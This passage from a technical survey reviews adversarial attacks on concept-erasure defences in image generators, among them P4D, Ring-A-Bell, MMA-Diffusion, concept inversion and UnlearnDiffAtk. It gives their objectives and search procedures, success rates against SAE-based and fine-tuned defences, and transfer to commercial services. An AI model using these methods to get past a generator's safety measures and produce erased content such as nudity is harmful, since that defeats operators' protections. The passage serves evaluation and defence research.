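P4D comes in two versions. P4D-N builds a prompt of 16 tokens from scratch, while P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every three of its tokens. Both have to end with real words, although gradients work on continuous vectors. Chin and colleagues handle this with a technique from PEZ, an earlier method for finding a prompt that matches a picture:

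1. Keep a continuous vector for every token in the search.
2. Round each vector to the nearest token in the vocabulary and compute the loss for the rounded prompt.
3. Apply the resulting gradient to the continuous vectors. After enough small changes, a different token becomes the nearest one.

The search runs for 3,000 steps. Every 50 steps, it compares the image from the current prompt with the original model's image, and it keeps the prompt whose image matches most closely. The final choice therefore depends on finished images, even though the gradient comes from single steps of image generation.

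Chin and colleagues tested prompts that produced nudity on the original model but not on ESD. P4D-N succeeded on 50.65% of them, P4D-K on 47.19%, and at least one of the two on 66.58%. Inserting random tokens into the prompt worked on only 14.13%, a much lower rate than in Zhang and colleagues' control. The two controls are hard to compare because Chin and colleagues excluded prompts on which ESD already failed and generated three images per prompt, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 tries. But the gap suggests that a random baseline is informative only if it gets as many tries as the attack.

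The two groups also disagree about which loss works better. One of Chin and colleagues' baselines fits a prompt to the noise in a reference picture, which is essentially UnlearnDiffAtk's objective. It succeeded on 26.59% of the ESD prompts, well below P4D. Zhang and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often than P4D, by 76.05% to 69.71%. The search space may matter more than the exact loss. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt and adds a few tokens, whereas the baseline has to find an entire prompt.

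Some prompts that P4D finds against one defence also work against others, but the rate depends heavily on the pair of systems. Chin and colleagues took the P4D-N prompts that had succeeded against ESD and tried them on two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion and on a generator with negative prompts, where between 62% and 97% succeeded. In the other direction, only 18% of the prompts found against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion worked on ESD. They then tried prompts that had beaten all four defences on other generators, and 56% produced nudity on SDXL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3. An attacker who can practise on a similar model can therefore expect some prompts to carry over.

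P4D found more working prompts against Safe Latent Diffusion, a defence that acts at run time, when Chin and colleagues switched the defence off during the search and on again for the test. P4D-N's success rate against the strongest setting rose from 25.67% to 40.98%. Searching for prompts with a run-time defence switched on can therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Searching with only a text encoder

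Ring-A-Bell needs neither the defended model nor the original denoiser. Hsu and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that have similar meanings but differ in the concept, such as a violent and a peaceful version of the same scene. They encode every prompt with a text encoder f and average the differences:

ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(Pᵢ with the concept) − f(Pᵢ without it)]

This is the same recipe as for a dense steering direction. A defender subtracts such a vector from the generator's activations, whereas Ring-A-Bell adds it to the embedding of an ordinary prompt P:

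target = f(P) + η ĉ

The number η sets how strongly the concept should be present. The target is a point in embedding space that usually matches no actual text, so the last step is to find a sequence of K tokens whose embedding lies as close to it as possible:

minimise over P̂: ‖f(P̂) − target‖²

Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of token sequences, combines and randomly changes them, and carries the closest ones into the next round. The algorithm requires no gradient. It also gets no feedback from the defended model, so it can stop only after a set number of rounds or once the distance is small enough. The attacker has to submit a prompt to find out whether it works.

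Ring-A-Bell is based on the idea that many defences only break the link between the concept and certain words. If the text encoder is unchanged, other words can still produce an embedding that carries the concept. Hsu and colleagues tested the attack on 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P, and report that it raised the success rate by more than 30% for most of the erasure methods. Because they prepared the prompts offline, they could also try them on commercial services, including Midjourney and DALL·E 2.

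MMA-Diffusion matches embeddings too, but it uses gradients. *MMA-Diffusion* (2024) presents it as an attack in two parts, one that constructs prompts and one that perturbs images. Only the prompt part matters here. The attacker writes an explicit prompt that a filter would reject, and the search looks for a different prompt with nearly the same embedding:

maximise over P̂: cos(f(P̂), f(P_explicit))

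where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The prompts in *MMA-Diffusion* have 20 tokens.

Sources differ on the access MMA-Diffusion requires. Deng and colleagues, in their work on identifying erased concepts, list it as a white-box attack. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), MMA-Diffusion relies on the text encoder to find its prompts. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is public, so an attacker can compute the encoder's gradients without access to the defended system. MMA-Diffusion is therefore a black-box attack against a block inside the denoiser.

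Neither Ring-A-Bell nor MMA-Diffusion seems well suited to defeating such a block, because both search for prompts whose embeddings strongly signal the concept. That signal should strongly activate the concept's usual features inside the denoiser, and SAeUron's gate responds to strong features. A prompt that produces the concept while keeping those features weak would be more dangerous, but an objective based on text embeddings cannot distinguish it from other prompts.

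### Learning a new token

Concept inversion can use inputs that are not words. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) adapted it from textual inversion in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They assume an attacker who has the defended model's weights but may not change them, knows which erasure method the model uses, and can find example pictures through an image search.

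The attacker adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and learns its embedding v from the example pictures:

minimise over v: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c(v))‖²

where z_t is a noisy example picture and c(v) is the encoded form of a prompt that contains the placeholder. Apart from the variable, this is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss. UnlearnDiffAtk has to replace its vectors with real tokens, whereas concept inversion keeps whatever vector it finds.

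Pham and colleagues used 6 pictures for a style, 25 for a person's face and 30 for an object. They optimised the placeholder's embedding for 1,000 steps, or 5,000 for faces. The attacker can then use the placeholder like any other word, for example in "a painting in the style of [placeholder]".

The main advantage of a free vector is its larger search space. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1 has 49,408 tokens, each a fixed point in a 768-dimensional space. A typed prompt can use only these points, but a learned embedding can lie anywhere between or beyond them, including in regions the defender never considered because no text leads there. Many different embeddings may also recover the same concept. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the defence STEREO uses inversion to find a series of embeddings that still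 regenerate a concept after partial erasure, then trains the model against them.

But a search doesn't necessarily find the best point in a larger space. Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N without rounding to real tokens, and its success on ESD's nudity prompts fell from 50.65% to 13.32%. They also tried textual inversion with three reference pictures per token and succeeded on only 11.91%. Pham and colleagues got much better results with more pictures and a different way of using the token, so a weak result from one inversion attack is little evidence of how well a more careful one would do.

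Two of the seven defences that Pham and colleagues attacked, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompting, act at run time, and both initially withstood the attack. Negative prompting replaces the unprompted estimate in classifier-free guidance with an estimate for the unwanted concept. Ordinary textual inversion failed against it because its loss, given above, contains only the denoiser's estimate for the learned token, which negative prompting does not change. The search therefore learned a token for an undefended generator, and the defence then pushed the image away from the concept as usual.

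Pham and colleagues changed the loss to include the defence. For negative prompting, they looked for a token that makes the complete guided estimate match the estimate an undefended generator would make for the concept. Safe Latent Diffusion's correction depends on the corrections at earlier steps. Storing all of them would have taken too much memory, so they approximated the correction at 35 evenly spaced steps. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting was the hardest defence to overcome, and they note that more memory would have allowed a better approximation. Unlike negative prompting, an SAE in the denoiser changes the denoiser's estimate itself, so the ordinary loss accounts for the SAE as long as the attacker leaves it on while learning the token.

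With these changes, concept inversion restored a good deal of what the seven methods had suppressed:

| Concepts | Measure | Erased | After inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | Images a classifier recognises | 9.89% | 57.94% |
| Two celebrities | Images a face detector recognises | 8.15% | 67.13% |
| Artists' styles | Human rating of similarity, out of 5 | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | Exposed body parts detected in 4,703 images | 26.21 | 170.93 |

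The unmodified generator produced 99.75 exposed body parts, fewer than the attacked models. The attacked models could produce more because Pham and colleagues put the learned token in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, while only 382 of the original model's pictures had shown exposed body parts.

Pham and colleagues' conclusion that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented" is too strong for their own results on objects. Inversion never recovered churches or springer spaniels from models treated with Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the generator to ignore a concept's words. It recovered chain saws in only 2% of images from models treated with Selective Amnesia. Pham and colleagues mention a few such failures and observe that these models can produce poor images even for prompts unrelated to the erased concept, so some of the apparent robustness may come from damage to the model's general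 ability to generate images.

### Where each input enters the generator

Adversarial inputs enter the generator at different stages, and the entry point determines which defences apply. A typed prompt passes through the most stages. The generator looks up an embedding for each token, the text encoder turns these embeddings into conditioning vectors, and the denoiser takes in these vectors through cross-attention.

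| Input | Intervention inside the text encoder | Intervention inside the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt, ordinary or optimised | Meets it | Meets it |
| Learned token embedding | Meets it | Meets it |
| Conditioning vector | Bypasses it | Meets it |
| Noisy picture of the concept | Bypasses it | Meets it in the remaining steps |

Pham and colleagues' learned embedding replaces one entry in the text encoder's lookup table, so it still passes through every layer of the encoder. Concept Steerers and Interpret then Deactivate, the two SAE methods that work in the text encoder, can therefore act on it. They may still fail, because a vector far from every real token could produce activations unlike any in the SAE's training data.

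A conditioning vector supplied directly to the denoiser bypasses the text encoder. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) search for such vectors as part of a defence. Their objective favours vectors that make the denoiser behave as it does for the concept but lie far from the concept's own embedding. They run several searches from random starting points, then edit the model's weights to resist the vectors they find. An attacker could run a similar search, but would need a service that accepts conditioning vectors. An operator can prevent this attack by accepting only text, or can apply the intervention to conditioning vectors just before they reach the denoiser, whatever their origin.

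Inside the denoiser, a defence's coverage depends on which layers it modifies. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CASteer* that information from the prompt enters only through cross-attention. CASteer steers the output of every cross-attention layer, so no text-based input can avoid it. SAeUron works at a single block. Typed prompts, learned tokens and conditioning vectors all influence that block, but they also act through cross-attention layers elsewhere in the denoiser.

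Attackers can also introduce a concept without text. Deng and colleagues test for this with partial diffusion, which gives the defended model a noisy picture of the concept partway through denoising and checks whether the model restores it. They found that several methods that resist adversarial prompts fail this test. A similar attack is possible on any service that lets users upload pictures to edit. CASteer would probably offer little protection against it, because the concept arrives in the image and the prompt can be empty. SAeUron might do better, because the activations it uses represent the whole image at that stage, including content that did not come from the prompt.

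### Prompts that only hint at the concept

Gaintseva and colleagues also use "adversarial" for prompts that describe a concept without naming it. They erased Mickey Mouse from an image generator and then asked for "a mouse from Disneyland". The generator still drew Mickey when the erasure used SPM or DoCo, two weight-editing methods, but not when it used CASteer. They apply the term to the nudity prompts in I2P as well, because many of those describe nudity without naming it.

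A person writes an implicit description of this kind in ordinary language, without an optimisation objective, gradients or feedback from the defence. It tests whether the defence covers the concept or only its name, which is a reasonable test because users can write such prompts by accident. An optimised prompt instead comes from a search, which typically tries many candidates and keeps the one that works best against the defended model or a stand-in for it.

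Activation-based defences have an advantage on prompts that describe a character without naming him. The denoiser has to represent Mickey Mouse to draw him, whether the user writes "Mickey Mouse" or "a mouse from Disneyland", and the activations should reflect this. CASteer's success on these prompts fits that explanation, but it gives little reason to expect success against an optimised prompt, because the search can favour prompts that produce unusual activations the defence fails to recognise.

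### Whether inversion recovers a concept or supplies it

A serious objection to concept inversion as a test of erasure is that textual inversion was designed to make a generator draw things that were not in its training data. A token that an attacker learns from 30 pictures of a parachute may itself contain a description of parachutes. The generator could then draw one from its general representations of fabric, ropes and sky, even if erasure had removed everything specific to parachutes.

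Pham and colleagues tested this possibility in two experiments. First, they trained two small generators on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, leaving the digit 0 out of one training set. Textual inversion reproduced zeros less well on the generator trained without them. They then tried to learn four film characters on Stable Diffusion v1.4. As a guide to its training data, they searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times and Gwen Stacy rarely, and they found no pictures of Spider-Man 2099. Inversion worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales than for the other two.

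Both experiments suggest that a token cannot easily supply a whole concept, but they do not rule out that it can supply part of one. Pham and colleagues judged the results by looking at sample pictures and did not measure how much worse the pictures of unfamiliar concepts were. Results on handwritten digits are also a poor guide to results on nudity or painting styles, which a large generator could assemble from many related concepts it has learned.

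Tokens learned on an erased model also produced the concept on the original model. Some researchers interpret this as evidence that erasure had only moved the concept to a different place in the embedding space, but it is also consistent with the token itself supplying the concept. Such a token would probably work on the original model too, because the two models share most of their abilities.

A better control would compare the defended generator with one that never learned the concept, using the same inversion, pictures, loss and number of steps for both. If the inversion worked equally well on both, the token would be supplying the concept. If it worked clearly better on the defended generator, that generator must have kept something the other one lacks. Training a second Stable Diffusion would cost too much, but a smaller version of the test is feasible with UnlearnCanvas. A researcher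 could fine-tune one copy of the generator on all the styles and another on all but one, then erase that style from the first copy. The base model may already know something similar to the style, so the researcher should also test how well it can learn the style before any fine-tuning. Partial diffusion needs the same control, because the noisy picture gives the denoiser some information about the concept.

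The objection is much weaker against optimised prompts. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 can carry at most 78 bits, which is enough to point to something the generator can already draw but far too little to describe a new visual style in detail. Random text contains no deliberate information about the concept, so its success against ESD shows that the concept was still in the model and that the original prompt could still reach it.

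Run-time blocks leave the concept in the weights, so inversion mainly tests whether the block can stop the concept from appearing in images. An operator who has promised to prevent nude images has failed if a learned token produces them, wherever the information came from. The control still helps explain the failure. If a token works equally well on a generator that never learned the concept, blocking the concept's own features more thoroughly may not help, and the operator would do better to refuse learned embeddings.

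## Sparse-feature ablation in the denoiser under attack

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron against UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity, styles and objects. The method let almost no nudity through and lost little accuracy on styles, but it lost a great deal on objects. The attack tests of SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch embedding replacement (PER) cover only objects, so most of the evidence is about the concepts that feature ablation handles worst.

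### Nudity

For the 143 nudity prompts of the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, Cywiński and Deja list twelve methods, of which SAeUron has the lowest attack success rate (ASR). These are five of them:

| Method | Type of defence | ASR before attack | ASR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Ablates SAE features at run time | 0.00% | 1.40% |
| EraseDiff | Fine-tunes the weights | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| SalUn | Fine-tunes the weights most relevant to the concept | 1.41% | 11.27% |
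| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes against adversarial prompts | 7.75% | 21.13% |
| SAFREE | Filters at run time, without training | 26.06% | 85.59% |

SAeUron's lead over EraseDiff is a single prompt. SAeUron's ASR of 1.40% is 2 successes out of 143 prompts, and EraseDiff's 2.11% is 3 out of 142, the number of prompts Zhang and colleagues count in the same set. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for SAeUron's rate extends to about 5%.

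EraseDiff changes the weights and does about as well, which also weakens Cywiński and Deja's argument that fine-tuning tends only to mask a concept. A combination of two fine-tuning methods in *EraseFlow* (2025) does about as well too, letting nudity through on 1.42% of prompts under the same attack. SAFREE's result, like the earlier one for Safe Latent Diffusion, shows that acting at run time does not in itself protect a model.

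SAeUron clearly affects ordinary pictures less than AdvUnlearn does. On COCO captions, Cassano and colleagues list an image-text match score of 30.89 for SAeUron, 28.14 for AdvUnlearn and 31.34 for the unmodified generator.

The other figures in the table probably come from more than one set of prompts. No whole number of successes out of 142 or 143 gives SAFREE's 85.59%, but 101 out of 118 does. *EraseFlow* lists the same 85.59% for SAFREE, and most of its other UnlearnDiffAtk figures also fit 118 prompts. For some other methods, *EraseFlow* gives different numbers from this table, with AdvUnlearn at 16.94% instead of 21.13% and UCE at 87.28% instead of 79.58%. Differences of this size are too small to account for the gap between SAeUron and SAFREE, but they make close rankings meaningless.

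One likely reason for SAeUron's good result is that it suppresses many more features for nudity than for anything else, which leaves an attacker fewer to work with. According to Cassano and colleagues, it suppresses the 205 highest-scoring features for nudity, compared with one for a style and at most 30 for an object. Such a broad intervention is practical against nudity because most ordinary pictures contain nothing similar, whereas erasing dogs this broadly could also affect cats, which the operator usually wants to keep.

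SAeUron's own developers reported the 1.40%, and the later SAE papers don't repeat the test. They evaluate nudity only on unoptimised I2P prompts. NudeNet also finds no nudity in an image that the intervention has ruined, so a low ASR needs a check on image quality under attack as well as on COCO captions.

### Styles

For styles, Cywiński and Deja optimised five extra tokens for 40 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. SAeUron's unlearning accuracy (UA) fell only slightly from its 96.76% on ordinary prompts, while the competing methods lost much more. They chart this result without giving exact values, so it is harder to compare with later work than the nudity result.

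The choice of block may explain much of SAeUron's robustness here. Styles depend almost entirely on the one block where SAeUron erases them, so an adversarial prompt has few other ways to bring them back, whereas other parts of the denoiser can still generate objects.

### Objects

The object tests use the same attack, again with five tokens and 40 iterations. Cassano and colleagues ran it on SAEmnesia and on PER, which they combined with the features of both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. Kim and colleagues ran it on SAEParate. The last column is UA after the attack divided by UA before it.

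| Method | UA before | UA after | Drop in points | Share of UA retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 49.5 | 40.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 40.1 | 58.9% |
| SAEParate | 94.9% | 49.7% | 45.2 | 52.4% |
| PER on SAeUron | 84.6% | 28.3% | 56.3 | 33.5% |
| PER on SAEmnesia | 91.1% | 56.2% | 34.9 | 61.7% |

If the classifier is right, every method in the table fails often under attack. With SAeUron, the classifier recognised the object that was meant to be erased on 65.8% of the attacked prompts, up from 16.3% before the attack. Even with SAEmnesia, the rate rose from 2.4% to 42.5%. In the abstract of the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues write that the method "remains robust to adversarial attacks", and in the summary for general readers they describe its erasure as harder for adversaries to undo. The claim in the summary is fair as a comparison with SAeUron,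 but the claim of robustness is hard to reconcile with a 42.5% failure rate.

The best method depends on the measure. PER on SAEmnesia has the smallest drop and retains the largest share of its accuracy, but SAEmnesia alone has the higher UA after the attack. PER's drop is smaller only because it starts 6.5 points lower. UA after the attack matters most to an operator because it measures how often the object gets through. Small differences in that score mean little, since Cassano and colleagues report a spread of ±2.4 points for PER on SAEmnesia and ±5.8 for PER on SAeUron on ordinary prompts, and none of the papers gives a spread for the attack results.

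Replacing activations instead of reversing features does not clearly improve robustness. PER lowers the after-attack UA by 5.9 points on SAeUron and makes almost no difference on SAEmnesia. Extending the replaced region by two positions instead of one hardly changes this, with after-attack scores of 28.8% and 54.6%. Like feature reversal, PER fails when a prompt evades the detector.

These attacks favour the attacker slightly more than the usual object test, in which Zhang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues optimise only three tokens. Three-token results for weight-editing methods are therefore not directly comparable with this table.

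The SAeUron row probably comes from a single run. The papers on SAEmnesia, SAEParate and PER all give exactly 83.7% before the attack and 34.2% after it, although their figures for SAeUron on the ordinary benchmark range from 78.82% to 87.16%. Independent runs would be unlikely to match to the decimal, so the later papers most likely copied the figures from an earlier one. SAEmnesia's row also appears unchanged in the PER paper, which shares several authors with the SAEmnesia paper. Cywiński and Deja provide separate support for the overall finding, reporting that SAeUron's accuracy on objects drops significantly under attack.

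Another group's paper, *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which introduces a rival erasure method, reports a similar weakness on SDXL-Turbo, a different generator that needs very few denoising steps. Among the several defences it compares, SAeUron erased concepts well under ordinary prompts but did worse against prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, while UCE, which was weak under ordinary prompts, did comparatively well. The paper attributes this inconsistency to such attacks transferring poorly between models and recommends building adversarial prompts specifically for SDXL-Turbo. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of how these methods would rank against an attack tuned to each of them.

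### Whether the objects really come back

Cywiński and Deja dispute that the drop on objects shows a real failure. At each iteration, UnlearnDiffAtk counts a success if the target is the classifier's most probable label. The classifier always assigns one of 20 object labels, even to a picture that contains none of those objects. They argue that SAeUron removes the object without replacing it with another, so the label becomes largely random and often matches the target by chance.

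They support this with pictures of four targets (architecture, flame, trees and statues) in which the object is still missing after a "successful" attack. They also used CLIPScore to estimate how well the pictures match the object's name. The average rose only from 0.2329 before the attack to 0.2403 after a successful one.

A simple calculation shows that guessing could matter a great deal. Suppose that the object never returns and that the classifier picks one of the 20 labels at random for each picture. Over 40 independent checks, the probability that it names the target at least once is

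1 − (19/20)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attack that never restored anything would then succeed about 87% of the time. If that rate applied to all the prompts on which SAeUron initially worked, its UA would fall from 83.7% to about 11%. The measured UA of 34.2% is well above that, so chance alone could in principle explain the whole drop. More generally, a UA based on the worst of 40 pictures is not comparable with a UA based on one.

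The calculation assumes that all 20 labels are equally likely and that the 40 guesses are independent. Neither is realistic:

- **Equal probabilities.** The classifier labelled most of ESD's pictures without an object as "sea" or "trees". If it called every empty picture "sea", the attack would always succeed when the target was the sea and never otherwise. The success rate across 20 objects would then be 5%.
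- **Independence.** The attack changes only five tokens and improves them gradually, so successive pictures may look alike and receive the same label. With 40 identical pictures, the classifier would in effect make one guess, and the success rate would again be 5%.

SAEmnesia's results also conflict with uniform guessing by the classifier. If the classifier guessed at random after perfect erasure, it would assign the target label to 5% of individual images, and UA would average at most 95%. SAEmnesia reached 97.6% before the attack.

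Guessing can still have a large effect even if it isn't uniform. If the checks were independent, a 2.2% chance of a wrong label at each one would explain SAeUron's drop. For the other four rows of the table, the chance needed is between 1.2% and 2.7%. Before the attack, the classifier named the target in 2.4% of SAEmnesia's pictures. At that rate, forty independent checks would produce at least one success 62% of the time, more than the 42.5% that the attack achieved.

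A 2.2% chance per check that the object actually reappears would lower SAeUron's UA by exactly as much as a 2.2% chance of a wrong label. Erased objects can also reappear without an attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a prompt that appears safe in one test can reproduce an erased concept from different, ordinary starting noise. Some successes in 40 attempts may therefore come from classifier errors, some from favourable starting noise and some from optimised tokens that defeat the block, and the published UA doesn't separate them.

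The CLIPScore result is also less decisive than it looks. Cywiński and Deja don't give the score for pictures that contain the object, so it is unclear whether a rise of 0.0074 is small. An average can also hide a minority of real recoveries. In a hypothetical case where an object's return raised the score by 0.05 on average and wrong labels left it unchanged, about 15% of the successes would be real. If an object's return raised the score by only 0.02, the share would be 37%.

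The results for styles show that the classifier does not always guess when a concept is missing. If it guessed uniformly among 50 styles, it would pick the target at least once in 40 checks about 55% of the time, yet SAeUron's accuracy on styles barely fell. The classifier's answer is probably stable because a picture still has some style after its original style is removed. Guessing could still be a serious problem for objects, since removing an object may leave nothing comparable to classify.

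PER fills the gap with background and leaves far fewer damaged pictures than SAeUron does. If the classifier mainly assigned the target label in response to grey blobs and similar damage, PER should have reduced the number of successful attacks, but on SAeUron it increased them. Damage is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the classifier would still have to assign an object label to a clean picture of an empty field.

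Cywiński and Deja's objection is strong enough that 34.2% should be treated as a rough lower bound on how well SAeUron withstands this attack. But their claim that the object stays absent needs more evidence than a few pictures and an average. People could inspect a random sample of the pictures counted as successful attacks without being told which method produced them. Researchers could also rerun each successful prompt from several new starting points. A prompt that really defeated the block should keep producing the object, while an accidental label would rarely recur.

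A third check would give random tokens the same 40 attempts as the optimised ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for nudity on ESD. If random tokens did as well against SAeUron, the gradient search would have contributed nothing, and the remaining step would be to count how many of the pictures contained the object.

The nudity test avoids most of this problem because NudeNet can return no detections. Part of the gap between SAeUron's failure rates of 1.40% on nudity and 65.8% on objects may therefore come from the scoring. The tests also differ in the number of suppressed features and in the generator, so these results don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

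### Ring-A-Bell and reworded prompts

Ring-A-Bell lowered the scores much less. Its original tests covered nudity and violence, so Cassano and colleagues had to adapt it to objects. For each object, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write seven pairs of prompts, one with the object and one without, then ran the attack with its default settings. Kim and colleagues also built pairs of prompts to test SAEParate.

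| Method | Source | UA before | UA after | Share of UA retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Cassano and colleagues | 82.0% | 79.5% | 97.0% |
| SAeUron | Kim and colleagues | 82.0% | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| SAEmnesia | Cassano and colleagues | 97.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| SAEParate | Kim and colleagues | 93.6% | 92.8% | 99.1% |

The two sources report the same score for SAeUron before the attack but slightly different scores after it. Kim and colleagues may have repeated part of the test, or one of the papers may contain a copying error. Cassano and colleagues did not report a Ring-A-Bell result for PER.

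These small losses are what one would expect from an attack whose prompts should strongly activate the very features that the SAE methods suppress.

Comparing the two attacks doesn't settle the dispute over guessing. Ring-A-Bell prepares its prompts in advance, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk checks the classifier's output after every iteration, so the classifier has many more chances to label an image as the target by accident. But UnlearnDiffAtk also uses gradients from the defended model, which should make it better at bringing the object back.

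A high UA after Ring-A-Bell is informative only if the same prompts produce the object on the unprotected generator. Neither group reports how often this happens. In *EraseFlow*, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded only 59.49% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.4 without any defence. Objects may be harder to elicit than nudity, because UnlearnCanvas fine-tunes its generator on captions with one fixed pattern, and the token sequences from a genetic search look nothing like those captions. If half of the prompts would have failed anyway, a UA of 97% could mean that the defence fails on about 6% of the prompts that work.

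Ordinary rewording can also weaken the block, so it may miss requests from users who have no intention of attacking it. Kim and colleagues tested SAEParate on combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style", using paraphrased templates, synonyms for the objects and natural descriptions of the styles. UA fell by 4.9 points, from 86.2% to 81.3%, while accuracy on related content that the generator should keep barely changed. SAEParate lost 0.8 points under Ring-A-Bell, but the two losses are not directly comparable because the rewording test used a harder erasure task and an SAE trained on an eighth of the prompts.

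### Whether one feature per concept makes the block more robust

Cassano and colleagues suggest that SAEmnesia's advantage over SAeUron comes from its use of a single feature per object, because a stronger link between concept and feature is harder for an adversarial prompt to disrupt. They don't test this hypothesis separately.

SAEmnesia's advantage under attack seems to come from better detection of the object, and does not seem to depend on how the method then removes it. The PER results are the best evidence for this, because PER uses the features only as detectors. After UnlearnDiffAtk, PER's UA was 28.3% with SAeUron's features and 56.2% with SAEmnesia's feature. This gap of 27.9 points is larger than the 23.3-point gap between the original methods.

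However, training with labels could improve detection even without confining the concept to one feature. SAEParate also trains with labels but uses one to four features per object. It retained 52.4% of its UA under UnlearnDiffAtk, closer to SAEmnesia's 58.9% than to SAeUron's 40.9%. Under Ring-A-Bell, SAEParate and SAEmnesia were almost equally robust. SAEmnesia's remaining lead may come from its use of a single feature per concept, but the two methods also differ in their encoders, loss functions and intervention strengths.

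Nudity fits the hypothesis poorly. In images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, SAEmnesia left 47 exposed body parts using one feature, while SAeUron left 18 using 205. With a second feature, SAEmnesia left 9. Cassano and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little nudity to concentrate the concept properly. They also changed the multiplier from −49 to −600 when they added the second feature, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger intervention. These prompts were not adversarial, but a feature that misses nudity in ordinary requests is a poor basis for resisting an attack. SAeUron's very low ASR on nudity also shows that a method can withstand UnlearnDiffAtk without binding the concept to one feature.

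Researchers could test this directly by training two SAEs with the same labels, encoder and data, one that concentrates each object in a single feature and one that spreads it over several. They would tune both to the same UA on ordinary prompts before attacking them, since a method that starts at 97.6% can fall further than one that starts at 83.7%. They could also record the strength of the selected features during successful attacks. If the features fell below the gate while the object appeared, the attack would have evaded detection. If they stayed above the gate, the object would have appeared despite the intervention, and a better detector would not help.

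### The missing test with learned embeddings

The papers on SAeUron, SAEmnesia, SAEParate and PER do not report tests against concept inversion, and no published tests have turned up elsewhere, so the methods' robustness to learned embeddings is unknown. Developers of other erasure methods do run this test. In their work on co-occurring concepts, Kim and colleagues attack each erased model with concept inversion, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell.

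The omission matters because a learned embedding gives the attacker more freedom than the real tokens used in existing tests. An embedding learned with the SAE switched on might keep the selected features below the gate's threshold or rely on features that the method never suppresses. SAeUron's code and checkpoints are public, so the test would not require retraining.

Concept inversion could also help resolve the dispute over guessing. The attacker learns one embedding without consulting the classifier and uses it to generate new pictures. The classifier would judge each picture once, so an occasional wrong label would affect the score much less than when any of 40 checks can count as a success. The researchers would still need a control generator that never learned the object.

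## Text-encoder features and steering directions under attack

Researchers disagree about whether blocking a concept is more robust to attacks in the denoiser, where SAeUron and its successors act, or in the text encoder, where Concept Steerers and Interpret then Deactivate (ItD) act. The published figures are hard to compare, partly because tests named after the same attack often used quite different prompts.

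### The case for each location

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) introduced ItD in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. They argue for removing concepts in the text encoder, because the text embedding supplies most of a picture's meaning and removing a concept there should be enough to keep it out of the picture. They add that many methods for modifying the denoiser mainly change the layers that process the prompt, so they work on text information anyway. They also worry that even small changes to the denoiser can have unexpected effects, because it runs about 50 times per picture.

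Their only evidence about robustness comes from AdvUnlearn, where adversarial training produced the most robust model when applied to the text encoder rather than to other parts of the generator. That result concerns adversarial training, so an SAE trained without adversarial prompts may not share the advantage. AdvUnlearn can also do a lot of damage. When Tian and colleagues used it to erase 50 celebrities at once, a face detector recognised only 2.84% of the pictures of 100 other celebrities, compared with about 90% for the unmodified generator. Some of AdvUnlearn's robustness may come from this damage.

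Cassano and colleagues, by contrast, expect text-only interventions to do poorly against attacks that exploit representations deeper in the model. They are clearly right about attacks that use conditioning vectors or noisy images, which never pass through the text encoder. Typed prompts and learned tokens pass through both the text encoder and the rest of the model, so how well text-only interventions work against them has to be measured.

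### ItD and Concept Steerers

UnlearnDiffAtk got nudity past ItD on 12.61% of prompts. Tian and colleagues list rates of 21.13% for AdvUnlearn, 76.05% for ESD and 66.90% for MACE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers and adds small trained modules to them. The AdvUnlearn and ESD figures match those in the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark and probably come from there. ItD's figure seems to come from a different set of prompts, because no whole number of successes out of 142 or 143 prompts gives 12.61%. Its lead over AdvUnlearn is therefore less certain than it looks.

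Tian and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as a red-teaming tool, which suggests that they ran a new search against ItD, but they don't say whether the gradients passed through the SAE. This matters because ItD applies its defence either fully or not at all. It reconstructs each embedding with the concept's features suppressed, compares the result with the original, and uses a threshold on the difference to choose which one continues through the encoder. If ItD classifies a prompt as harmless, the original embedding continues with no defence applied. A hard threshold provides no useful gradient, so UnlearnDiffAtk would find such prompts mostly by luck. An adaptive attack could add a loss term that favours embeddings on the harmless side of the threshold.

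Kim and Ghadiyaram tested Concept Steerers on more attacks, but only with prompts that other researchers had already published. None of these prompts had been found by attacking Concept Steerers itself. The table gives the share of prompts that produced images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Defence | Where it acts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
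| None | | 88.10% | 95.70% | 98.70% | 69.70% |
| Concept Steerers | Text encoder | 7.02% | 6.00% | 1.99% | 2.11% |
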